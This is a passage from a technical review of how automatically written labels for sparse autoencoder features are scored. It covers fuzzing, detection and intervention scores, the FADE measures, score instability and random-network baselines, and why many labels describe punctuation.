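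For fuzzing, the two groups are the correctly and incorrectly marked snippets.

The activating snippets include ten from each tenth of the activation range, so these scores measure how well a label fits the whole range. The narrower labels generated from the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive text, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened.

Fuzzing and detection miss different errors in labels. Suppose a feature activates on full stops that end an apology, but its label is "full stops". In fuzzing, every correct mark is on a full stop and most incorrect marks are not, so the label scores well. In detection, nearly every snippet contains a full stop, so the label is almost useless for telling which snippets activate the feature. A label that names the right kind of passage but the wrong token can do well on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend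 using more than one score.

Embedding scoring needs no judgement from a language model. An embedding model converts the label and each snippet into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating snippet $x^{+}$ is closer to the label $z$ than a random non-activating snippet $x^{-}$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\mathrm{sim}(z, x^{+}) > \mathrm{sim}(z, x^{-})\big)$$

Embedding scoring costs about $50 per 100,000 features, less than a tenth as much as detection, but its scores match human judgments less closely. Human raters judged how well 81 labels described about 700 snippets. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. Raters judged how well a label described a given snippet, not how much other text it would fit, so their ratings don't test precision either.

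All three scores have the weakness of the worked example. If the non-activating snippets are random, few of them fit the label, so the score drops very little even when the label is far too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for such problems in two ways. One test removes half of the inputs that a correct label covers, and the other adds inputs that it should not cover. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1, and the intersection over union of the inputs that activate the feature and those that fit the label. Recall and AUROC failed. So did correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, which is how researchers usually compute simulation scores. In the worked example, the correlation between fitting the label and activating the feature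 would be only 0.20 over all one million windows.

### Tests with close negatives

One remedy is to test labels on inactive text that closely resembles activating text, because it is the most likely to prove a label wrong. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* because, they argue, automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several unrelated uses. For the feature that responds to "under someone's belt", a random sentence about the weather doesn't test the label "belt", but a sentence about a leather belt shows that the label is too broad.

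The choice of negatives can change a score substantially. In the worked example, about two in 100 random inactive windows fit the label. If 50 in 100 close negatives fitted it, balanced accuracy would fall from 0.94 to 0.70 with no change to the feature or the label. The lower score would show that the label is too broad, but it would not estimate precision in ordinary text, because the sample is deliberately difficult.

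Ma and colleagues also use counterexamples to improve labels. Their explainer revises a label repeatedly, exploring alternative revisions as branches of a tree. The finished label has separate components, so it can describe each use of a feature that has two. They report that both changes improved the labels and that testing on close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

*Automating interpretability with agents* describes a manual check of the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 dictionary, in which 38% of the labels from EleutherAI's software failed, some because they were too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank selected activating examples as weak evidence for a label and correct predictions on unseen active and inactive text as moderate evidence. In their ranking, the strongest evidence comes from close negatives and counterexamples, and from showing that the label distinguishes its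 feature from similar ones. Detection does not test this last property, because two features with the same label can both score well.

Counterexamples matter most when a label names something abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses them to test features that seemed to represent reasoning. Some were versions of reasoning texts that had strongly activated a feature, but the feature was no longer active on them. The features may instead have been responding to something simpler that often occurs alongside reasoning.

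### Purity and the other *FADE* measures

*FADE* tests a label on four measures, three of which concern the text on which a feature is active. For clarity, a language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text:

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation on a text written from the label, and $a_n$ is the activation on a random text. Clarity tests sensitivity, with 0 meaning that the label doesn't help activate the feature and 1 meaning that the activations on the two kinds of text separate completely.

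Responsiveness uses the same formula with natural text in place of generated text. The researchers take samples from different activation levels, and a language model rates each sample as clearly, partly or not at all about the label's subject. Purity uses the same ratings to test whether the feature's strongest activations are all on that subject. Its formula is average precision:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

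At each activation threshold $j$, $p_j$ is the share of samples above the threshold that are on the subject, and $r_j$ is the share of all on-subject samples that are above the threshold. For example, four texts, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, might be about regret, regret, cooking and regret. Then $p$ at the three texts about regret is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is their average, 0.92.

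Purity is low when a feature responds to several unrelated subjects but its label names only one. It is less useful for finding text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, because a sample chosen by activation level seldom includes such text. Responsiveness and purity also exclude samples rated as only partly on the label's subject, so they don't measure how well a label performs on borderline text. In a comparison of raters on Neuronpedia's labels, GPT-4o judged 24,766 samples to be partly on the label's subject and 19,716 to be clearly on it.

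Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from each of several dictionaries. The table gives the averages for two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B. The word-statistics labels come from TF-IDF, an old method that picks out words unusually frequent in a text.

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
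| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Word statistics | 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Clarity is the lowest figure in every row. The labels are better for describing text on which the feature is active than for producing new text that activates it, as with "belt". They are also worse for the larger dictionary, perhaps because its features are narrower and harder to describe exactly. Word statistics did about as well as Neuronpedia's labels on clarity and better on responsiveness, though worse on purity.

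The same comparison casts doubt on simulation scores. Puri and colleagues compared the top tenth of Transluce's neuron labels, ranked by simulation score, with the whole sample. The top tenth had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness, and its purity was worse. Keeping only the labels with high simulation scores would not have removed the neurons with several unrelated uses.

### Features that miss text like their own examples

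Low clarity could come from the label or the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separates the two by leaving out the label. Tian, Tian and Hu show a language model 15 short activating examples, ask it for ten new texts of the same kind, and count how many activate the feature. This measures sensitivity as if the feature had a perfect label. When they added automatic labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

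The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features drawn at random, 2,061 were active often enough to test and stayed active when the researchers shortened the features' examples. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

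To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human raters compared 62 texts that had not activated a feature to that feature's real examples. The raters did not know whether each text had activated the feature. They judged 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of activating texts, and only one non-activating text unrelated. So the features failed to activate on text that a person would put in the same category.

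Rewriting the label may not help for these features. A feature might be active on some requests for forgiveness and inactive on others for no reason a reader could put into words. One known cause is feature absorption. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific feature for algebra is active instead. The short label "mathematics" is then wrong about algebra, and an accurate label would need a list of exceptions.

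The figure of about 6% of well-scored features may be too low, because the sample favoured common features that need little context and left out nearly 80% of the features drawn. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases instead of new examples. Their measure is the chance that a feature $i$ which is active on a text $x$ stays active on a paraphrase $x'$:

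$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\, i \text{ active on } x}\; P\big(i \text{ active on } x'\big)$$

They studied GPT-2 dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. For rarer features (here, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$, while dictionary size made almost no difference. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity in dictionaries with more active features. The studies differ in model, test text and choice of features, and it isn't clear which pattern is more general.

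The paraphrase study suggests that researchers can rely more on activations far above the top-$k$ cutoff. In one dictionary, features that had barely made the top $k$ dropped out 94.1% of the time after a paraphrase, while those furthest above the cutoff dropped out only 0.6% of the time. Some of these features were right to drop out, since a feature for a particular word should become inactive when that word changes. But a label that names a subject implies that the feature should stay active when the text is reworded.

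### Predicting the effect of a change

The scores so far concern the text that activates a feature. Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests a label against the feature's effect on the output. The model continues a prompt $x$ twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. A scorer reads each continuation, and the researchers record the probability $p$ that it assigns to the label $z$:

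$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed continuation}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal continuation})\big]$$

A positive intervention score means the label becomes easier to guess after the change. Strong changes can make a model repeat a few words, which makes almost any feature easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only for changes of equal strength. Intervention scoring does not measure whether the label describes the text that activates the feature.

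One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that look uninterpretable on a public page may need a label that describes their effect on the model's output instead of the text that activates them.

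*FADE*'s fourth measure, faithfulness, asks how often the label's subject appears in the model's output when the researchers set the feature to different strengths. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations on the subject with the feature off, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Neuronpedia's labels on the smaller dictionary in the table averaged about 0.2. If the subject never appeared with the feature off, even the best setting produced it in only a fifth of continuations on average. The measure does not cover whether the altered text still makes sense, and a label gets no credit for correctly describing what a feature suppresses.

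In a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had already found that high-scoring labels could fail this kind of test. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match the other prompt. They found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the answers as their labels implied.

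Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a general reason for such failures in their paper *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Running a model on ordinary text shows how it behaves only for the activations the text produces, and changing a feature can move the model to activations outside that range. They prove that, in general, no score computed only from observed activations and outputs determines the effect of a change, or even the direction of that effect.

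In their example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Turning off the feature that a discovery score ranked first barely changed this probability, while turning off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and dictionaries. Predictions based on how a feature's activity varied with the output got the direction of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations, were right in 91% to 97%. The activity-based predictions may have done so badly partly because they used only the last token, so a feature that was inactive there had a predicted effect of zero. Labels that the explainer writes from activating text rest on the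 same kind of observation as these activity-based predictions.

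## Whether the scores measure the label

The usual tests can miss that a label is too broad. Several recent studies also give reason to doubt that the scores depend much on the label at all. Simple rules that don't use the label can outperform language-model scorers. Drawing new examples can change the scores more than switching to another kind of sparse autoencoder. Features of a network with random weights can score almost as well as those of a trained one.

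### Passing the test without the label

For fuzzing, the software also has to mark tokens in the non-activating snippets. None of those tokens is active, so it needs a separate way to choose which ones to mark. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the marks alone are often enough to tell activating snippets from non-activating ones.

Chen analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. A typical run has 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. In an activating snippet, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's highest. In a non-activating snippet, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up.

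Weakly active tokens therefore count towards $n$ without getting a mark. Suppose the activations in a snippet are 10, 4, 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. Four tokens are active, but only those with activations of 10 and 4 reach the threshold of 3. If every activating snippet were like this one, activating snippets would have two marks each and non-activating snippets would have four.

In the real runs, activating snippets had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones had 3.6. Chen's simplest rule is to answer "no" if a snippet has exactly $n$ marks and "yes" otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that originally scored these runs reached 0.838. For one feature, every activating snippet had one mark and every non-activating snippet had two, so the rule was right on all 25 snippets.

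The table compares several such rules with language models on the same test sets. The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations.

| Test set | Rule that ignores the label | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | "No" if the snippet has exactly $n$ marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.838 |
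| Fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | "No" if the snippet has exactly $n$ marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Activity only in the first five snippets | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first rule has an unfair advantage because it uses $n$, which a scorer does not know. The second rule does not use $n$. Chen found it after looking at the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 more features, where it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On the 27 Gemma runs, its lead was too uncertain to show that it was better.

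The rule about the middle token works because the software centres activating snippets on their strongest token. In the other snippets, it places the marks using the same random seed every time, and they rarely fall in the middle. The simulation rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest snippets first. GPT-4 was not given that order, so its lower score does not mean it missed an obvious clue.

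Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the snippets in every run, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

These results show that a high fuzzing score could come from the marks. To find out whether it does, Chen gave the non-activating snippets marks copied from activating ones. A rule that uses only the marks can never do better than

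$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks in the two groups differ. It is 1 if no pattern of marks occurs in both groups and 0 if every pattern is equally common in both. Copying the marks brings it to about 0, and the counting rule duly fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. That model had evidently been judging the text.

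The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the marks to some extent. It accepted activating snippets with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other activating snippets from the same run. Those snippets may simply be harder to judge, but Llama accepted them only about 4 points less often. Chen could not repeat the copied-marks test with Gemini because its provider had shut the model down.

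### A test without the clues

Chen also built a simulation test without the position clue. It uses 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the token with the strongest activation can be anywhere in the window. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when given the real label, and 0.013 when given another feature's label. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, with averages of 0.194 and 0.019.

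This is the best reply to the objection because only the label changed between the two conditions. The labels do contain information about their features, and a scorer can use it.

But a label's score also depends on the text used to test it. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored snippets and 0.331 on the new windows for the same features. A follow-up experiment traced the difference to the snippets' shorter length (17 tokens against 64), not their centring. A researcher could therefore raise a label's score by testing it on shorter text.

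It is less clear whether the clues also change which features score highest. Jev's rankings of the 49 features on the two sets had a correlation of 0.732, and a test that Chen specified in advance found no evidence that the clues reorder features. That test may not be very sensitive. When Chen planted a clue, scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so there was little reordering for the test to find. The study does not show that published rankings are wrong, but it can't rule out that some are.

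Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a label. The score should beat every rule that ignores the label, and a label taken from another feature should not beat those rules. The average fuzzing score on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 runs, 0.838, fails the first condition. A public score is therefore hard to interpret without these comparisons, even if the scorer based its answers closely on the label.

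### How much a score changes when the test is repeated

Even a scorer that relies entirely on the label could give unstable results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the procedure at a time to see how much the scores changed. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment, taken from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model.

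They compared four corpora and two explainers, and compared each label's original wording with three paraphrases. They also made five random draws of ten examples from each feature's 100 strongest. In a separate experiment, they held these factors constant and compared three sparse autoencoder designs.

Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

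The variance between features, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$, measures how much their typical scores differ. The variance within features, $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$, measures how much one feature's score changes between repetitions. Suppose three features typically score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.1. If each feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 between repetitions, the ICC is 0.99 and the ranking will almost always be the same. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the ICC is 0.5 and the features will often change places.

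Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the features differ by less than noise alone would produce. In each cell, the first value is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
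| Examples drawn | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

As the bottom row shows, paraphrasing a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, so those scores depend more on the label's meaning than on its exact words.

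The row for the examples drawn is the most worrying, because a fresh sample from the same corpus should not matter much. In all five draws, one Pythia feature received almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, that variation must have come mostly from the text used to test it.

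The poor results for fuzzing should be interpreted with some caution. Average fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. Paulo and colleagues found much higher fuzzing scores, which also agreed fairly well with human ratings. The version that van der Ben and colleagues used may have picked up too little about the features for there to be anything stable to measure.

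### Procedure against architecture

Researchers often use these scores to decide which sparse autoencoder design is better. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. The design accounted for 0–3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus.

The corpus and the draw of examples each accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did in all eight cases. For simulation on Pythia, for example, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. The explainer and the wording of the label also usually mattered more than the design, but not for detection on Apertus. So if two papers used different corpora and one reports a slightly higher average score, the difference may not be due to their autoencoders. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*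 (2026) similarly notes that automatic scores rarely show statistically significant differences between designs.

The percentages depend on the range of options the researchers tried. Their corpora ranged from web text to program code, while the three designs may be about equally easy to label. A feature may also respond to something different in code than in prose, and if it does, its score should change. Neither point explains the instability between random draws from the same corpus.

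### Steady averages and unstable rankings

On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, although the ICC was only 0.18. An average over more than 200 features can stay stable even when individual scores change a lot, because some rise while others fall.

The features' detection scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 within each draw. The test used ten activating and ten non-activating snippets, so one changed answer moves a score by 0.05. That could be enough to move a feature from the middle of the ranking to near the top.

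To measure the effect on rankings, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features in each pair of draws. If $A$ and $B$ are two such sets, the Jaccard index is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They then divided this overlap by the value expected from random choice. For detection, the overlap was 2.1 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 times chance on Apertus. Two random sets of ten from 240 features share 0.4 features on average, so on either model, two draws would typically have less than one of their top ten features in common.

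A researcher who keeps only the best-scoring labels before grouping them into themes is selecting partly at random. Different features would pass with another draw of examples, so a theme might gain or lose members for reasons unrelated to the model or the text.

Averages can also vary between draws. Across the same five draws on Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Researchers who used only one draw could have reported that the labels were fairly good or useless, depending on which one they used.

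The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact values may not carry over to other settings, but its practical advice doesn't depend on those values. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws, which multiplies the amount of scoring, and reporting how stable the results are. They also warn against relying on a score with an ICC below 0.5.

### Features of a random network

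Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scores on untrained networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Another control replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and its scores were close to chance. So the scores fall when there is no regularity to describe, but the regularity need not come from training.

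A random network still has some regularity because it starts from the same vector each time the same word appears. A sparse autoencoder can find that vector and produce a feature that is active only on "bridge". The label "the word 'bridge'" would then be correct, and its high score would be justified.

Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of the feature's total activation, across its top-activating examples, that falls on token $v$. The entropy is

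$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy is zero if all of a feature's activity is on one token and increases as the activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In the random copies it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. The fuzzing scores barely differed between the trained models and the random copies, even though training had changed the features a great deal.

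The result is weaker for small models. The random version of Pythia-70M scored noticeably worse than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Scores can distinguish trained networks from random ones only in some cases.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted what a sparse autoencoder could learn about a trained model, mainly Gemma 2 2B. In one version, every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

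This is a weak test of labels, even though the result looks damaging. The explainer and the scorer use only a feature's activity, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder in this version was trained.

The decoder directions could also move a long way towards something meaningful despite the restriction on them. A direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in a space of this size would seldom reach even 0.1.

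Freezing the encoder at random values is a better test, because it largely fixes which text activates each feature. With the encoder frozen this way, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Scores dropped when the activity was random, but it is surprising that so many features still had a usable description.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently score well on reconstruction, a standard measure, and still miss most of the true features.

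The random baselines show that one cannot infer from a high score that the network learned the feature. But none of these results shows that labels are false or that trained models have no meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. In the chatbot example, a feature from a random network that was active on "sorry" would still be a decent way to count that word in the replies. It could support a claim about a theme of the text, but it would be no evidence that apology is a theme of the model.

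### Low scores and features without a pattern

Low scores can be as hard to interpret as high ones. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a forum post from 2026, describes a test on 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from each feature's five strongest examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested them on the sixth to fifteenth strongest. Two other sets of labels came from natural language autoencoder explanations of the same examples.

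All three sets scored close to chance on both detection and fuzzing. In the embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer to non-activating text than to activating text.

The author came to doubt the experiment's design, especially the decision to write labels from the top five examples and test them on weaker ones. For instance, one feature's three strongest examples are about selling products on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, and one of its labels mentions Redbubble. The fourth example looks like a page from an online honey shop, the seventh is a software release note, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit.

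The split may well have lowered the scores, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. For most features, the fifteenth strongest example in a large corpus is still very strong, and a good label should fit it. It seems more likely that many of these features had no clear pattern to describe. Meng and colleagues found no clear pattern in more than three quarters of the features they checked by hand, from a dictionary of the same size for the same model. At that rate, about 31 of the 40 features would have had none, and a sound test should score their labels near chance.

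Chen's objection could also apply to this experiment, which used EleutherAI's scoring software. Chen found that the current version of that software has marking clues much like those on Neuronpedia. If the clues were present in this experiment, the low fuzzing scores suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not exploit them.

### Scoring a feature without a label

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) leave out the label and test whether the feature itself has a recognisable pattern. In their main test, an evaluator sees five snippets, four that activate the feature and one "intruder" that does not, and tries to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

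People took this test on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the other snippets came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Most of the 56 features therefore had a pattern that a person could recognise without being told what it was.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. It usually did slightly worse than the people, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too obscure for them to notice. A method that takes less compute, which checks whether activating snippets have similar text embeddings, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

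Tests that use labels can also agree with people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders for image models and found that the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another, but a score based on written descriptions matched people's judgements in a user study.

An intruder test is most useful alongside an ordinary score. If people can find the intruder but the label scores badly, the label needs rewriting. If they can't find it, a better explainer probably won't help. Running the test on the 40 Gemma features would show which of these cases accounts for their near-chance scores.

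The human results have some weaknesses. Paulo and Belrose were the human evaluators, and they knew what kind of pattern to expect. The intruder snippet also had marks on randomly chosen tokens. The number of marks matched the average for the activating snippets, but their positions might still have revealed the intruder. If a feature's marks always fall on two neighbouring words, an evaluator could spot a snippet with two scattered marks without reading it.

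Success on the test also doesn't depend on what kind of pattern the feature has. If four snippets have commas marked and the fifth has random words marked, the intruder is obvious, and the feature gets a high score even if it responds to every comma.

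## Why so many labels describe punctuation or syntax

Grouping features by their labels is likely to produce a group about punctuation. On Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map, the heading "Punctuations" covers at least seven features whose labels all describe the ends of sentences or clauses. Three of these labels begin "sentence-ending full stops", "sentence-final periods" and "sentence-boundary tokens". Skipping such a group, as in the chatbot example, is safe only if its features actually respond to punctuation.

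### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation is that the labels are right. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each token's activation separately, and part of each activation represents which word or punctuation mark the token is and its grammatical role. An autoencoder that left out this information would have a large reconstruction error, so training produces many features that represent it.

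The other explanation is that the labels are wrong because they describe where a feature is most active, which may differ from what it represents. A feature that represents the topic of a whole sentence may be most active on the full stop at the end. An explainer given a short window of text with the full stop marked will then describe the punctuation instead of the topic.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the labels are right, a better explainer will only make them more precise, and finding more content features will take a different kind of autoencoder. If the labels are wrong, the dictionary already contains more content features, and they only need new labels.

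A feature is hard to label when its activation peaks on full stops but varies with the subject of the sentence. The table gives invented activations on the full stop for two features.

| Sentence | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| We are so sorry about the delay. | 9 | 9 |
| Please forgive our mistake. | 8 | 8 |
| Your parcel arrives on Monday. | 9 | 1 |
| The shop opens at nine. | 8 | 0 |

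Features A and B could both get the label "full stops at the end of a sentence". The label would be right for A but not for B, which barely activates on most full stops.

A researcher can tell these features apart by making two edits to the text. Replacing the apology with a sentence about opening hours, while keeping the full stop, lowers B's activation but not A's. Replacing the full stop with an exclamation mark, while keeping the apology, should lower A's activation, while B's may move to the new mark. If B instead stops activating, it depends on both the full stop and the apology, and neither "full stops" nor "apologies" would be an accurate label.

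The same dictionary may contain many features like A and some like B, so both explanations can be true, and the useful question is how common each kind is.

### What models store at punctuation marks

Features like B can exist only if models gather information about a sentence at its punctuation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of how models represent positive and negative feeling, found that they do. The researchers changed the activations on commas and full stops, which express no feeling themselves, and found that these marks were often about as important for sentiment tasks as the phrases before them, and sometimes more so.

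Models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set some activations to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model did badly when they zeroed the activations at full stops and question marks, and did well when they kept almost no others. The same was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

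In GPT-2's last five layers, the important token was the question mark. This part of the result is unsurprising, because the question mark ends the prompt and the model has to have its answer ready by then. A second experiment is more informative about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation on the first full stop with the one from a different prompt, then asked about that prompt's first sentence. In GPT-2, the swap worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the other prompt jumped from about 20% to about 60% at the same layer. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

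Many public dictionaries are for Gemma models, so a researcher should not assume that the full-stop features in these dictionaries summarise sentences. But the result does not rule this out, because a model can store information at a full stop without depending on it if the same information is available elsewhere.

There is also evidence of misleading peaks in Gemma itself. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers had often suspected that such features were accidents of training. To check this, Sun and colleagues removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had almost no such features, so the original ones reflect something in the model.

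Some features do respond to surface properties of the text. One class depends on a token's distance from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text, and another depends on the token's part of speech. An explainer could easily label a feature of the first class "sentence boundaries", which is close but leaves out the feature's dependence on distance.

Another class of features stays active over long stretches of text and seems to follow whatever the passage is mainly about, rather than a fixed subject. In one passage, one of these features was active on facts about a casino, while another with a nearly opposite decoder direction was active on the search for a buyer. In a different passage, the same two features were active on healthcare and on a press conference.

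Sun and colleagues tested this by turning up each feature while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which of the two features' examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that gave the clearest results, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features may still have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If they don't, every fixed label for them is wrong, whether it describes punctuation or a topic.

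A feature's information can also last longer than its activation peak. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along a feature's decoder direction after the feature had been active. Suppose this strength is 1 on an average token, 5 where the feature is active, and 2 ten tokens later. It was 4 above average and is now 1 above average, so the persistence after ten tokens is 1/4, or 0.25.

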